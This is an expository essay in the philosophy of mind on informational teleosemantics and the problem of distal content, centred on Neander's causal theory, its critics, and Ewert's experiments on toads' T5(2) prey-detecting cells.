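# Informational teleosemantics and distal content: which cause in a chain a representation has the function of detecting

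## Causal chains, selected functions and the problem of distal content

Informational teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about what makes a brain state represent one thing and not another. Its central claim is that a state represents whatever the system producing it was selected to respond to, through natural selection or a similar process. The American philosopher Fred Dretske gave the approach an early form in the 1980s, and Karen Neander worked it out in far more detail in the 2010s. Any perception results from a chain of causes, and both philosophers had to explain which of those causes it represents.

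When a worm crawls past a toad, light bounces off the worm, enters the toad's eye and leaves a worm-shaped pattern of stimulation on the retina. The optic nerve passes a signal to the midbrain, where a cluster of cells known as T5(2) cells begins to fire, and the toad goes for the worm. The firing seems to be about the worm, but the philosopher of biology Justin Garson points out in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that the toad's visual system has the function of producing this firing in response to worms and also the function of producing it in response to worm-shaped retinal patterns. Causes close to the cells along the chain are *proximal*, and those farther away are *distal*. The *distality problem*, or problem of distal content, is to explain why a state represents a distant cause and not a nearer link in the same chain.

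People's behaviour makes it hard to believe that perception represents only the light reaching the retina. Someone who sees a chair across the room walks over and sits on it, so their action is directed at the chair rather than the light.

### Content, error and information

The *content* of a representation is what it represents as being the case, and so what must hold for it to be correct. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau pictures content as a line that divides all the ways the world might be into those that would make the representation true and those that would not. Where the line falls depends on which link in the causal chain we choose. Suppose someone drags a strip of cardboard past the toad and the cells fire. The toad has made a mistake if the firing has the content that a worm is present, but not if the content is only that a certain pattern lies on the retina.

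*Misrepresentation* occurs when a representation's content doesn't match its target. Many philosophers hold that nothing counts as a representation unless it could in principle misrepresent. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Neander gives the example of a person who sees crumpled newspaper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. The neural state that does the representing is the vehicle, the newspaper is its target, and the content is *cat*.

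Teleosemanticists want to explain why a representation has the content it does in terms that a natural scientist could accept, without using words like "means", "believes" or "interprets". One thing they can use is *natural information*, which one event carries about another by being caused by it or correlated with it, with no interpreter needed. On Dretske's strict definition, a state R indicates a condition C only if C obtains and the probability of C, given R, is one, so long as certain background conditions hold. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor in a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells. If squirrels began to press the doorbells too, a ring would stop indicating a visitor. Neander prefers a causal definition, on which R carries information about C when C causes R. On either definition, information is never false, since a ring with nobody at the door carries no information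 that somebody is there. Information alone therefore cannot be content, because content has to allow for error.

### The crude causal theory

The simplest causal theory of content cannot account for error. On this theory, which Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory, a representation R has the content that an F is present if and only if Fs, and only Fs, cause Rs. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of Joan, whose belief that there is a cat is usually caused by cats but on one occasion is caused by a small fox. Intuitively, Joan is mistaken, but the crude theory implies that she isn't. Because a fox has caused a belief of that type, the content of the belief becomes *a cat or a small fox is present*, which is true. The same reasoning applies to any apparent error, since whatever caused it becomes part of the content. Fodor called the wider difficulty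 the disjunction problem, after the "or" in such contents.

The crude theory has a second fault, which would remain even if only cats, and never foxes, caused Joan's belief. The cats would cause it by way of cat-shaped patterns on her retina, and those patterns cause the belief just as reliably as the cats do.

### What functions add

Unlike a mere cause, a function sets a standard that an item can fail to meet. The pineal gland has the function of secreting melatonin, and a gland that secretes none still has that function, which is why we call it damaged. Most teleosemanticists explain functions by their history. An item's *etiological function* is what past items of its type did that explains why items of that type were selected or retained. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce, so pumping is the function and thumping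 is a by-product. Functions can also be lost. Penguins descend from birds whose forelimbs evolved for flight, but penguin flippers no longer have that function.

Histories other than natural selection over many generations might also establish functions. Papineau appeals to learning and Dretske to conditioning. Garson would count differential retention, where some items persist because of what they do and others disappear, even if none of them make copies of themselves. But on this theory the function can't come from somebody's intention, as a trackpad's function comes from its designer, because intentions already have content and the explanation would be circular.

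Basing functions on history has a counterintuitive consequence, however. Donald Davidson imagined a chance collision of particles that produces an exact physical duplicate of him, called Swampman. Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on the etiological view its parts have no functions and its brain states have no content, even though it seems to hold a conversation. Neander and Ruth Millikan accept this result and hold that the contrary intuition is mistaken. Others take it as a reason to look for a notion of function that doesn't depend on history.

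Dretske combined information and function in 1986 by proposing that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Things do not always perform their functions, so a state can represent a cat when there is only a fox. The resulting belief is false because the state has failed to perform its function, much as a damaged gland might.

A representation usually involves two systems that have functions. The *producer* makes the representation, and the *consumer* uses it to do its own job. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the beaver is the producer and the neighbours who dive for cover are the consumers. Inside a frog, the visual system is a producer, and the motor machinery that shoots out the tongue is a consumer. Informational teleosemantics explains content mainly by the producer and what it responds to. Millikan's theory, its best-known rival within teleosemantics, explains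 content by what has to be true of the world for the consumer to succeed.

### Dretske's bacterium

After making room for error in his account, Dretske found a case in which he could not say whether an error had occurred. Certain ocean bacteria live without oxygen. They contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, which line up with the Earth's magnetic field and so steer the bacteria down towards sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead a bacterium upwards to its death. Dretske had been looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and this looked like a good example.

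Whether this is a misrepresentation depends on how we describe the magnetosomes' function. If their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, the bar magnet has caused a misrepresentation. If it is to indicate local magnetic north, they have worked correctly, because the direction they indicate is local north while the bar magnet is in place. Both descriptions fit the evolutionary history, in which bacteria with working magnets did better because they followed the field to the sediment.

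The distinction between a heart's pumping and its thumping does not help here. Thumping contributed nothing to the survival of the heart's owner, whereas the bacterium survived by aligning with the field. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, quotes Neander as holding that a system selected for doing one thing by doing another was selected for doing both. On this view, the toad's visual system has both the function of responding to things like worms and the function of responding to the light they reflect. Appealing to functions alone explains how a representation can be wrong, but gives no reason to prefer either the worm-like things or the light as its content.

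The bacterium is a slightly awkward model for the toad because sediment does not cause the magnetic field. The two are correlated because of the direction of the Earth's field in the waters where these bacteria live. Dretske's definition of indication allows for this, since it requires only a dependable connection, not a causal one. Neander's causal definition rules out the sediment, and it implies that the magnet carries no information about oxygen. It does not rule out the worm, the light or the retinal pattern in the toad's case, because all three cause the firing. Dretske's own solution was to look to creatures that can learn new sensory routes to the same thing, an idea related to the one Peter Schulte later built on.

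### Which cause, and which property

The problem of distal content is easily confused with *property indeterminacy*, the problem of which of several co-occurring properties a state represents its object as having. Even if the toad's cells represent the worm and not anything in the toad's eye, they could represent it as a worm, as something edible, or as a small elongated object moving along its longest axis. Philosophers have defended all of these answers, and the toad's midbrain does not obviously settle which is right. In Fodor's version, all the flies in a frog's pond, and nothing else there, are small dark moving things, so snapping at flies benefits the frog exactly as much as snapping at small dark moving things.

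In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), Neander separates the problem of distal content from problems about which property a state represents. She sets out six challenges for a theory of content. Most concern properties, such as why a state represents green and not some artificial property that has always accompanied green, or why we see a figure as a diamond and not as a regular square. Distal content is the sixth challenge, and she gives it its own chapter.

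William Roche and Elliott Sober found a more formal way to see that questions about the "or" and questions about the chain are separate. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, treat the disjunction problem as a choice between simultaneous candidates (a dog, or a dog-or-distant-fox) and the distality problem as a choice between earlier and later ones (a dog, or the retinal state it causes). They then examine theories that use nothing except causes and probabilities. Write B for the occurrence of the belief, D for the presence of a dog and S for the retinal state. One such theory identifies the content with whichever candidate makes B most probable. It can prefer "dog" to "dog or distant fox", provided that dogs bring on the belief more reliably than foxes do. It can never prefer the dog to the retinal state. Once it is settled whether S has occurred, the dog makes no further difference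 to B, and so

Pr(B | D) = Pr(B | S) × Pr(S | D) + Pr(B | not-S) × Pr(not-S | D).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of Pr(B | S) and the smaller number Pr(B | not-S), so it cannot exceed Pr(B | S). B is therefore always at least as probable given the nearer cause as given the more distant one.

If the theory is reversed, so that the content is whichever candidate B makes most probable, a different problem arises. For some probability distributions, the dog is now more probable than the retinal state. But it can never be more probable than "dog or distant fox", because a disjunction is at least as probable as either of its parts, whatever the evidence. Roche and Sober examined eight basic theories and 240 hybrids of them. Some could handle the disjunction problem and some the distality problem, but none could handle both. This result applies to theories without a further ingredient,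 such as a function, and gives some support to those who want to add one.

Some of the literature calls these problems "vertical" and "horizontal", but the labels are easy to confuse. Garson reports the distality problem as the horizontal one and the question about properties as the vertical one, yet one can just as well picture the chain running upwards from the sense organ to the world. Knoll (2015), in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, follows Georges Rey in using the labels differently again. In that usage, the horizontal project is to find out what role content plays in explanation, and the vertical project is to reduce content to something non-mental. Neander calls the question about the chain the problem of distal content. "Distality problem" and "property indeterminacy" are clumsier than the spatial labels, but they make clear which problem is meant.

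### Terms for neural networks

The distality problem also arises for artificial neural networks, especially language models, where the chain might run from an event to a person who writes about it, then to the text, and then to the numbers inside the model. A language model receives text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of *layers*. Each layer transforms the numbers, or activations, it receives from the previous one. A *feature* is a direction or pattern of activation that is active for a recognisable kind of input, such as text about a particular city. The *prediction head* is the last step, which turns the internal activations into probabilities for the next token. During training, the *loss* is a number that measures how badly the output missed its goal. For next-token prediction, it measures how little probability the model gave to the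 token that came next. An automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal settings, to reduce the loss. *Pre-training* is the first and usually much the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text. *Fine-tuning* is further training on examples, ratings or rewards.

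## Neander's response functions: being selected for what one responds to

Neander's theory depends on the idea that a system can have the function of responding to a particular cause, but some of the best-known defenders of teleosemantics deny that there are such functions. On the etiological view, an item's functions are among its effects, as pumping blood is an effect of the heart. When a worm sets off the toad's T5(2) cells, being set off by the worm is how the firing came about, not one of its effects. It therefore seems to be the wrong kind of thing to be a function, however useful it may be to the toad. Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, lists Ruth Millikan, Papineau and Nicholas Shea (in a 2007 paper) among those who reject functions of carrying information. Shea does think that representations must carry information, but he treats this as a requirement separate from their function.

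Millikan has a further argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates with her own eyesight. A correlation between red things and a type of visual state has to hold across everyone who has states of that type, but Millikan's visual system cannot have the function of ensuring that other people's visual systems produce the state only when something red is present. The correlation is a by-product of many visual systems working properly, much as the heart's thumping is a by-product of its pumping.

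### The pineal gland

Neander replies to the first objection with the example of the pineal gland, which makes an animal sleepy by releasing melatonin. One version of the gland might release melatonin when the light dims, another when the light brightens, and a third at random. All three make the same hormone, with the same effect on the animal. But an animal that is active by day will do best with the first, because the others will often put it to sleep when it should be feeding or watching for predators.

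The glands differ in fitness because they have different triggers. So if the gland that reacts to dimming light spreads through the population, selection has favoured it for releasing melatonin *in response to dimming light*, and not just for releasing melatonin. Neander calls this a *response function*, a function "to respond to something by doing something". She can therefore agree with her critics that functions concern what an item does, while holding that a description of what the gland does is incomplete unless it includes the trigger.

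Whether a gland has the function of responding to dimming light depends on how ancestral glands timed their release of melatonin. A critic might describe the advantage without mentioning a trigger, by saying that selection favoured releasing melatonin at night. But that description would also fit a gland that ran on a built-in timer and did not respond to light.

### From response functions to content

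Neander builds her basic theory of content, which she calls CT (for "causal theory"), on functions of this kind. Let R be a type of state that a sensory system produces, and let C be a type of event or condition in the world. Then:

A representation R has the content *there's C* if and only if the system has the function of producing R in response to C, in virtue of its being C.

If an experimenter sets off the toad's cells with an electrode, the firing has the same content as on any other occasion, because that content comes from the system's history. The cells don't have the function of responding to electrodes, so the firing misrepresents.

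Neander offers CT as a theory of sensory and perceptual states only, not of thoughts or beliefs. These states include some that never reach awareness, such as those that register the orientation of edges. CT is also a theory of what a representation represents, not of what makes something a representation. Without that restriction, CT would imply that a rise in melatonin has the content that the light is dimming. Neander briefly suggests that a representation must belong to a system that evolved to mirror the world. Mendelovici and Bourget (2020), in *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality*, find it unclear how a state with the content CT assigns it would meet this condition, since nothing in CT requires mirroring.

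The account depends heavily on the phrase "in virtue of". Suppose that a brown millipede crawls past the toad and the cells fire. We need to know which of the millipede's properties made the difference. Collier tests each property by asking whether the cells would still have fired without it. They would have fired at a millipede of another colour, so being brown is irrelevant, and at an earthworm, so being a millipede is irrelevant too. They would even have fired at the red earthworm *Eisenia foetida*, which is distasteful to toads, so on this test being prey makes no difference either. But they would not have fired if the millipede had lacked its worm-like shape and motion, a combination that Collier calls "wormy".

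The same phrase separates properties that always went together in the past. If every worm that ancestral toads ate had been brown, brownness would have been as good a sign of a meal as worminess, but the cells would still have been responding to shape and motion. It also excludes artificial properties such as *grue*. Something is grue if it is green and someone observes it before 2040, or else it is blue. Every green thing our ancestors saw was also grue. But a visual system that responded to grueness as such would have to be ready to change its responses in 2040, and ours has no mechanism for tracking the date.

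The phrase does not exclude the pattern of light on the toad's retina, which also causes the firing and does so in virtue of its own shape and motion. So Neander needs a further rule, the distality principle, to prefer the worm.

### Information as causation

Neander's causal definition of information fits closely with CT. She means *singular* causation, in which one particular worm causes one particular burst of firing, and nothing has to be true of toads or worms in general. This lets her avoid Millikan's argument about correlations, because a visual system can respond to the red thing in front of it without this implying anything about anyone else's visual system.

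The appeal to singular causation also avoids a difficulty for Dretske's strict definition of indication, which requires certainty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, selection can only favour a state for indicating something if some states of that type did indicate it. But on the strict definition, none of them did unless all of them did, at least in the same region and period, so there could have been no errors during selection. With singular causation, ancestral toads could have lunged at many twigs, provided that worms caused the firing often enough for the response to benefit them.

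Neander does not insist on the word "information" and accepts that her theory could be stated in terms of causes alone. Manolo Martínez, who reviewed her book, thinks it should be, because "information" already names a quantity with a rich mathematical theory, which Neander does not use.

### Are response functions new, and are they definite enough?

Martínez finds Neander's reply to the first objection compelling but doubts that it separates her view from Millikan's. In 1984 Millikan had already described *relational proper functions*, which are functions to produce something that bears a specific relation to something else. Her first example was the device in a chameleon whose function is to match the animal's skin colour to whatever it is sitting on. This is plainly a response function. Neander concedes the point in a footnote but does not explain what she and Millikan then disagree about.

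Martínez suspects that the disagreement seems larger than it is because Neander moves too easily between the claim that a producer has the function of making a state in response to something and the claim that the state itself has the function of carrying information about that thing. The pineal gland may well have the function of releasing melatonin at night, but it does not follow that melatonin has the function of carrying information about the time of day, as opposed to causing sleepiness. Neander can avoid the gap by definition, since for her the claim about the state simply restates the claim about the producer. But Millikan also accepts functions of that sort, which she calls derived proper functions.

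None of this refutes CT, which refers only to the producer's function. But it does mean that the melatonin example shows only that response functions exist, which Millikan need not deny, and leaves open whether they determine what a state represents. Neander needs a separate argument that they do, and she looks for one in how cognitive scientists explain perception.

Martínez's other, deeper criticism is that CT makes content only as definite as the facts about which properties are causally relevant, and those facts may not be very definite. What we count as a cause often depends on the context. Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues, whose 1959 study of the frog's visual system started much of this discussion, described what they found as "a system for detecting an accessible bug". In a context like theirs, it seems reasonable to say that the frog responds to bugs by responding to how they look.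 CT would then allow the content *bug*, which Neander wants to exclude.

Collier's test has the same weakness. It asks whether the cells would have fired if the thing had not been a bug, and the answer depends on what we suppose was there instead. The cells would fire at a strip of cardboard of the same shape, which makes being a bug look irrelevant, but they would not fire at bare ground, which makes it look relevant. Neander can insist on changing one property while keeping the others fixed, and for many purposes that is the right way to look for causes. But she then has to defend it as the right way for a theory of content, because she can't get the answer from the causal facts alone.

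### Correlation without causation

Like Dretske, Todd Ganson thinks that a state can carry information about something that does not cause it. Some predators are born with an aversion to the bright colours of poisonous frogs. In *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, Ganson points out that the predator's visual state is caused by the colours and not by the poison they are correlated with. If harmless mimics replaced most of the poisonous frogs, the colours would still trigger the same visual state and the same retreat, but the predator would miss good meals. Only the correlation would have changed, so Ganson concludes that information about danger, and not just a reaction to colour, explained why the behaviour used to succeed.

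He treats the shadow reflex of some molluscs in the same way. These molluscs close their shells when the light suddenly drops, and in their usual habitat such a drop makes it more likely that a predator is near. If they moved to a habitat without predators, a drop in light would still set off the reflex, but the closures would be false alarms.

In both examples, the dangerous animal is a cause. The frog causes the predator's visual state, and an approaching hunter casts the shadow the mollusc responds to. Only the property of being dangerous plays no causal part. Common causes are a harder test for Neander. Falling air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings storms, so the needle carries information about a storm that did not move it. *An Alternative to the Causal Theory of Perception*, also by Ganson, accepts that perception cannot rest on accidental correlations. But a correlation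 from a common cause is not accidental. If the reason for requiring causation is to rule out accidental correlations, the requirement is stronger than it needs to be.

Collier turns this thought into a rival theory, on which R has the content *there's C* if and only if the system has the function of producing R in such a way that R covaries with C. One state carries information about another, on this view, whenever it changes the other's probability, so that

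Pr(C | R) ≠ Pr(C).

This condition is very weak, and selection has to supply the remaining constraints. A toad benefits from its prey detector only if prey is present often enough when the cells fire to make lunging worth the effort. More accurate detectors also require more resources. Collier therefore expects selection to favour the detector whose Pr(prey | firing) comes closest to the value that gives the greatest net benefit, rather than the most informative detector.

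Collier's main reason for preferring covariation is that content should explain behaviour. Someone looks at a barometer, comes to believe it will rain, and picks up an umbrella. The needle caused the belief, but the prospect of rain explains why they take the umbrella. Collier argues that prey likewise explains the toad's lunge, and that CT cannot give the firing that content because being prey does not cause the firing. The covariation theory gives the firing two contents, *wormy* and *prey*. Collier uses the first to explain how the visual circuit works and the second to explain why the toad attacks.

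However, if the firing of the cells has two contents, it can be correct under one and mistaken under the other, as it is when a distasteful red earthworm sets off the cells. Dretske faced the same conflict with his bacterium and regarded it as a problem. Collier can reply that different explanations call for different verdicts, but then there is no single answer to whether the toad has made a mistake.

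Ganson (2026), in *The dual role of sensory systems*, comes to a similar view about moths that flee from bats. High-frequency sound shaped the evolution of the moth's hearing, and the threat from bats shaped the evolution of its flight response. Ganson grants that Neander has argued convincingly that, in cognitive science, such a system should be understood as reporting on the sound. He adds that sensory ecologists, the biologists who study what information organisms need and how they get it, must also treat the system as reporting on the threat. Neander could accept this if she were willing to say that her theory describes one of several kinds of content, since Ganson is not claiming that the contents she assigns are wrong.

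If a representation must be caused by what it represents, it also cannot represent the future. A chemical clock in the cells of mouse-ear cress, a small flowering plant, makes its leaves open at sunrise. In complete darkness, the clock reaches a state that normally comes three hours before sunrise. Pridmore (2022), in *Circadian clocks signal future states of affairs*, argues that on theories like Millikan's, which base a signal's content on how its user uses it, this state signals that the sun will rise in three hours. A response function could at most give it a content like "the sun rose 21 hours ago", because the sunrises that set the clock are all in the past.

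Neander can answer that a plant's clock is not a sensory system, so CT was never meant to apply to it. In mammals, the melatonin release in her own example largely follows an internal clock that daylight resets, so the pineal gland is not simply reacting to the fading light. This does not damage her argument, which needs only that what triggers a response can affect fitness.

### Contents that no ancestor encountered

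CT has trouble explaining how a system can represent anything new. A system has the function of responding to C only if its ancestors responded to C and did better as a result. But perception does not seem limited to what our ancestors came across. David Hume imagined someone who had seen every shade of blue except one and could still form an idea of the missing shade. An animal today might see something move at a precise speed that never mattered to its ancestors.

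Neander deals with this by letting a system acquire functions for a whole range of states at once. In a mercury thermometer, for example, similar column heights correspond to similar temperatures, and greater heights to higher temperatures. A temperature the thermometer has never registered still has its own height, determined by its place in the series. Neander calls a set of representations *analog* when similarities and differences among them mirror similarities and differences among the things they represent. Her addition to CT, CDAT ("Causally Driven Analogs and Teleosemantics"), applies to systems that have the function of producing such a set in response to conditions in the world. Each state in the set then represents the condition in the matching place, even if that condition never occurred during selection. CT applies as before to systems without this kind of function.

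CDAT does not cover colour. We represent certain shades of red and violet as more alike than either is to yellow. But Mendelovici and Bourget point out that the light-reflecting properties behind the red and the violet are less like each other than either is like the one behind the yellow. Because our colour representations don't mirror the properties that cause them, CT has to explain their contents, and it can't account for representations of new colours. Neander dismissed Hume's missing shade as "too far-fetched to worry us". Mendelovici and Bourget reply that some neon colours, or even quite ordinary ones, may never have occurred in the circumstances that gave our visual system its functions.

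Even where CDAT does apply, it may not settle what the new states represent. Mendelovici and Bourget (2019), in *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, call this the interpolation problem. They imagine a system that represents acceleration with five states, S1 to S5. Selection has given it the function of producing S1 when acceleration is zero, S2 when it is between 0 and 1 metre per second squared, and S5 when it is above 5. S3 and S4 never occurred during selection. Their place in the series suggests that they divide the range from 1 to 5 between them, but not where the boundary falls. S3 might cover 1 to 2 and S4 2 to 5, or the boundary might be at 4.

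Neander allows an analog system to distort distances, so equal steps between the states need not correspond to equal steps in acceleration, whereas equal rises of a thermometer's column correspond to roughly equal rises in temperature. The five states could be evenly spaced while the accelerations they stand for are not, and the history of selection is compatible with many different distortions, so neither the spacing nor the history fixes the boundary. Suppose the system produces S3 at an acceleration of 3. This is an error if the boundary is at 2, but correct if it is at 4. Neander also can't fix the boundary by saying that S3 represents whatever accelerations now produce it, because S3 could then never be wrong, which was the problem with the crude causal theory.

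## What the toad's prey detector represents

On Neander's theory, the firing of a toad's T5(2) cells represents whatever the toad's visual system has the function of responding to with that firing. Finding out what the cells respond to takes experiments, and the German neurobiologist Jörg-Peter Ewert began a long series of them in the early 1960s. He moved dummies past common toads and counted how often the animals turned to face them. He and his colleagues then recorded from single cells to find out which ones' firing varied across the dummies in the same way as the turning.

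### Worms and antiworms

A toad that notices prey turns towards it, follows it, fixates it and snaps. It seldom turns towards things that don't look like prey, so the number of turns per minute measures how well a dummy lures the toad. In *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, Ewert, Borchers and Wietersheim (1978) report that they showed 20 toads black stripes moving against a white background, 7 centimetres from the toad's eye. The smallest dummy was a 2.5-millimetre square. They lengthened one pair of sides in steps, up to 25 millimetres, and kept the other pair at 2.5 millimetres.

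The effect of lengthening the stripe depended on how it moved. When it moved along its long axis, as a worm does, a longer stripe was, within limits, a better lure. When it moved broadside, which the laboratory called an "antiworm", the toads turned toward it less and less often as it got longer. They were responding to the relation between shape and movement, not to shape alone. Ewert, in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, points out that a horizontal stripe is a worm when it moves sideways and an antiworm when it moves up or down.

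The team then looked for cells that fired in the same pattern. They recorded from 18 T5(2) cells in paralysed toads, and from five other classes of cell in the retina and the areas it feeds. For each class, they correlated the curve of firing against stripe length with the curve of turning. With worms, the correlation was about 0.9 for every class, so it did not distinguish between them. With antiworms, it was still 0.9 for the T5(2) cells, 0.8 for the best retinal class, and between 0.2 and 0.5 for the rest. The T5(2) cells were selective, but squares also made them fire at an intermediate rate.

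Later recordings from freely moving toads connected the cells more closely to behaviour. When a worm-like stripe came into view, the firing rate climbed steeply, and the toad turned just after the peak. The same stripe moving broadside produced only one or two impulses, and the toad stayed still. Electrical stimulation of the tectum close to these cells made toads turn or snap with no prey in sight. The cells also tracked the real size of a square as its distance varied, while cells in the retina tracked the angle it took up in the visual field. (In immobilised toads, both had tracked the angle.)

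The selectivity depends on inhibition from a neighbouring region, the pretectal thalamus, which contains cells that respond to large objects and to objects extended across their direction of movement. Ewert's group recorded from the same T5(2) cell before and after destroying this region on one side. After the lesion, the cell fired extremely strongly in response to both worms and antiworms, and the toad tried to catch both. Toads with such lesions treat any moving object as prey and no longer flee from threats.

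Toads do not have to learn the preference. Tadpoles, which eat plants, lack it, but young toads have it after metamorphosis, before they have caught anything. But experience can change it. Toads repeatedly fed from an experimenter's hand lost much of their selectivity and began to treat large moving objects, such as the hand, as prey. When researchers inactivated a forebrain area involved in learning, the original preference came back.

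### Three candidates

The three main candidates for what the firing represents are a small elongated thing moving along its long axis, a worm, and food. Each also includes a location, because each cell responds to only one part of the visual field. All three correctly describe an ordinary meal, but they differ in whether they correctly describe other things that set off the cells.

| What sets off the cells | Small elongated thing moving along its axis | Worm | Food |
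|---|---|---|---|
| Edible earthworm | correct | correct | correct |
| Edible woodlouse | correct | mistaken | correct |
| Distasteful red earthworm | correct | correct | mistaken |
| Cardboard strip moving lengthwise | correct | mistaken | mistaken |
| Stripe moving broadside, after the lesion | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |

Ewert prefers the name "prey detectors" to "worm detectors". By "prey" he means a category of shapes, which he defines by what toads try to catch. The category includes beetles, woodlice, worms and millipedes, which are all narrow for their length and move in the direction they point. A cardboard strip belongs to it just as much as a millipede does. His terminology therefore counts against *worm* but does not favour *food* over the first candidate.

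### Why selection history does not choose

When the three properties always occur together, there is no single answer to which of them the toad's ancestors benefited from detecting. Fodor shows this with a pond where the flies and the small dark moving things are the same objects. In such cases, asking what the ancestors benefited from detecting does not settle what the detector represents.

The same result holds even when the properties come apart now and then, as Martínez shows in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* (2013). Take any property F that a detector might be for. The detector is on or off, F is present or absent, and each of the four combinations has an average value w for the animal's fitness. The detector's contribution to fitness is then

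FC(F) = P(F) × [P(on | F) × w(on, F) + P(off | F) × w(off, F)] + P(not-F) × [P(on | not-F) × w(on, not-F) + P(off | not-F) × w(off, not-F)].

Suppose that a toad's cells fire 100 times, 80 times at edible worms and 20 times at drifting twigs, and that each worm adds 5 units of fitness while each lunge at a twig subtracts 1. If we treat the cells as a food detector, they have 80 hits, which add 400 units, and 20 false alarms, which subtract 20, for a total of 380. If we treat them as a detector of small elongated things, all 100 firings are hits, which add 3.8 units on average, and the total is again 380. Occasions when the cells don't fire add the same amount either way. Changing what we say the cells detect only relabels the same events, so we can't use the total to decide which label is right.

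One reply is that selection is a causal process, and not every property present contributes to it. Elliott Sober distinguished selection *for* a property, the one that caused an item to be selected, from selection *of* whatever else the selected items had. This distinction rules out properties that made no causal difference, such as the worms' colour, but not their shape and movement, which set off the cells, or their food value, which kept the toads alive.

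Neander (1995) imagines a mutation in a population of antelope that alters the structure of their haemoglobin. The altered haemoglobin takes up more oxygen, which lets the antelope live at higher altitudes, and those that can live there leave more offspring. Selection favoured the new haemoglobin both for taking up oxygen and for letting antelope live higher up, since it did the second by doing the first. Every step in this causal chain is something the haemoglobin was selected *for*, and none merely accompanied the others.

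The toad's prey detection has the same structure. The visual system finds worms and similar animals by responding to a certain shape and movement, and it gets the toad food by finding them. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, describes such candidate contents as standing in an "in order to" relation, from low contents, which are close to what triggers the state, to high contents, which are close to what makes the behaviour beneficial. Each end has an advantage. In the twigs example, the low content is correct all 100 times but is worth only 3.8 units when correct, while the high content is correct only 80 times but is worth 5.

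### Neander's case for the visible configuration

Neander chooses the low content, which she describes as a configuration of visible features. Her theory, CT, leads to this answer because it counts only the properties in virtue of which something sets off the cells. But she wants to show that the answer is plausible independently of CT, so that it can count as evidence for the theory.

Her first reason is based on what the toad can tell apart. The cells respond to a cardboard strip that moves the right way but not to a nourishing object that moves the wrong way, so *food* only loosely describes what the toad can detect. The philosopher Paul Pietroski's example of the kimu, an imaginary species, makes the same point more sharply. The kimu climb a hill at dusk because a brain state draws them to the red of the sunset, and the climb happens to take them away from their predators. Selection preserves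 the brain state because it keeps them safe, but no kimu can recognise a predator, and it would be odd to say that the state represents the absence of one.

Neander's second reason is how vision scientists explain prey recognition. Ewert's group explains it in toads by describing two sets of cells. One responds to an object's extension along its direction of movement, and the other responds to extension across that direction and inhibits the first. Nutritional value plays no part in this account. It helps explain why toads evolved the circuit, but a theory of vision, Neander writes, "is primarily concerned with explaining visual processing".

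She also rejects Dretske's 1988 proposal that a state represents whatever is most probable given that the state has occurred. This would make contents too vague. Given a burst of firing, the target is more likely to be somewhere in the left half of the visual field than at one particular spot, yet the toad aims at that spot.

On Neander's account, a toad that lunges at cardboard has wasted its effort, but its visual system has not misrepresented anything, because a small elongated thing really was moving along its axis. Neander regards this as an advantage. Bergman reports that Neander finds it strange to attribute an error to a system that is working as it should. People often make mistakes when nothing is wrong with them, but Neander attributes these to learning and inference, where a good method can lead to a false conclusion. The toad's visual system can still misrepresent. In the lesion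 experiment, when the damaged system fires at a stripe moving broadside, the firing represents a configuration that isn't there.

But the low content is less useful for explaining why behaviour fails. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, holds that a toad snaps at a piece of cardboard because it falsely represents prey. Neander has to give a longer explanation, in which the toad correctly represents the shape but the shape does not belong to anything edible. That explanation is not wrong, but it places the failure in the world rather than in the toad's representation.

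### Egan's objection: the right content, but no work for functions

In *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science*, Egan (2022) thinks Neander's chapter on the toad should end the dispute among teleosemanticists in favour of the view that the cells, if they represent anything, represent the visible configuration. But Egan thinks the same facts undermine teleosemantics. To explain how toads recognise prey, scientists must find the cells responsible and specify exactly what activates them. They can do both without knowing what the cells evolved to do. They can work out the cells' function only after mapping their responses, and by then the explanation is complete. In Egan's view, the claim that the cells represent a moving worm-like thing is a convenient description of those responses and adds nothing of theoretical importance.

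Neander argues that scientists rely on functions whenever they call a system impaired, since a system can malfunction only if it is supposed to do something. Egan answers that the mathematics in a theory of vision already provides a standard for error. Suppose a device adds numbers, and we have a scheme for reading its physical states as numbers. If it is given 57 and 43 and goes into the state for 99, it has made a mistake, whatever its history.

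This works less well for the lesioned toad. The damaged circuit also computes a function, one that gives a high value for almost any moving object, and by that standard it makes no mistakes. Its firing at an antiworm is an error only if we take the intact circuit as the standard, and the mathematics gives no reason to do that. Selection history would give a reason, but so would the fact that most toads have intact circuits. Egan is right that Ewert did not need evolutionary history to describe the cells, but they may still respond as they do because of what their predecessors did for ancestral toads.

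### Combining the candidates

Another proposal, which Artiga attributes to Nicholas Agar in 1993, is that the state represents all of these properties together, so that the firing of the toad's cells would mean something like *small, elongated, moving, nutritious thing*. This gives the state a single content that includes both what triggers the cells and what benefits the toad.

Artiga objects that finding a single content is easy if any content will do. A theory on which every mental state means that today is Tuesday would have no indeterminacy either. If the content includes every property that mattered to selection, it becomes something like *small, elongated, moving, nutritious, non-poisonous, fitness-enhancing thing*, which no scientist attributes to a toad. The combination also fails to give equal weight to the two sides, because a conjunction is false if any part of it is false. Firing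 at cardboard is therefore a mistake on Agar's view, just as it is if the content is *food*, and someone persuaded by Neander's argument about error will object to both for the same reason.

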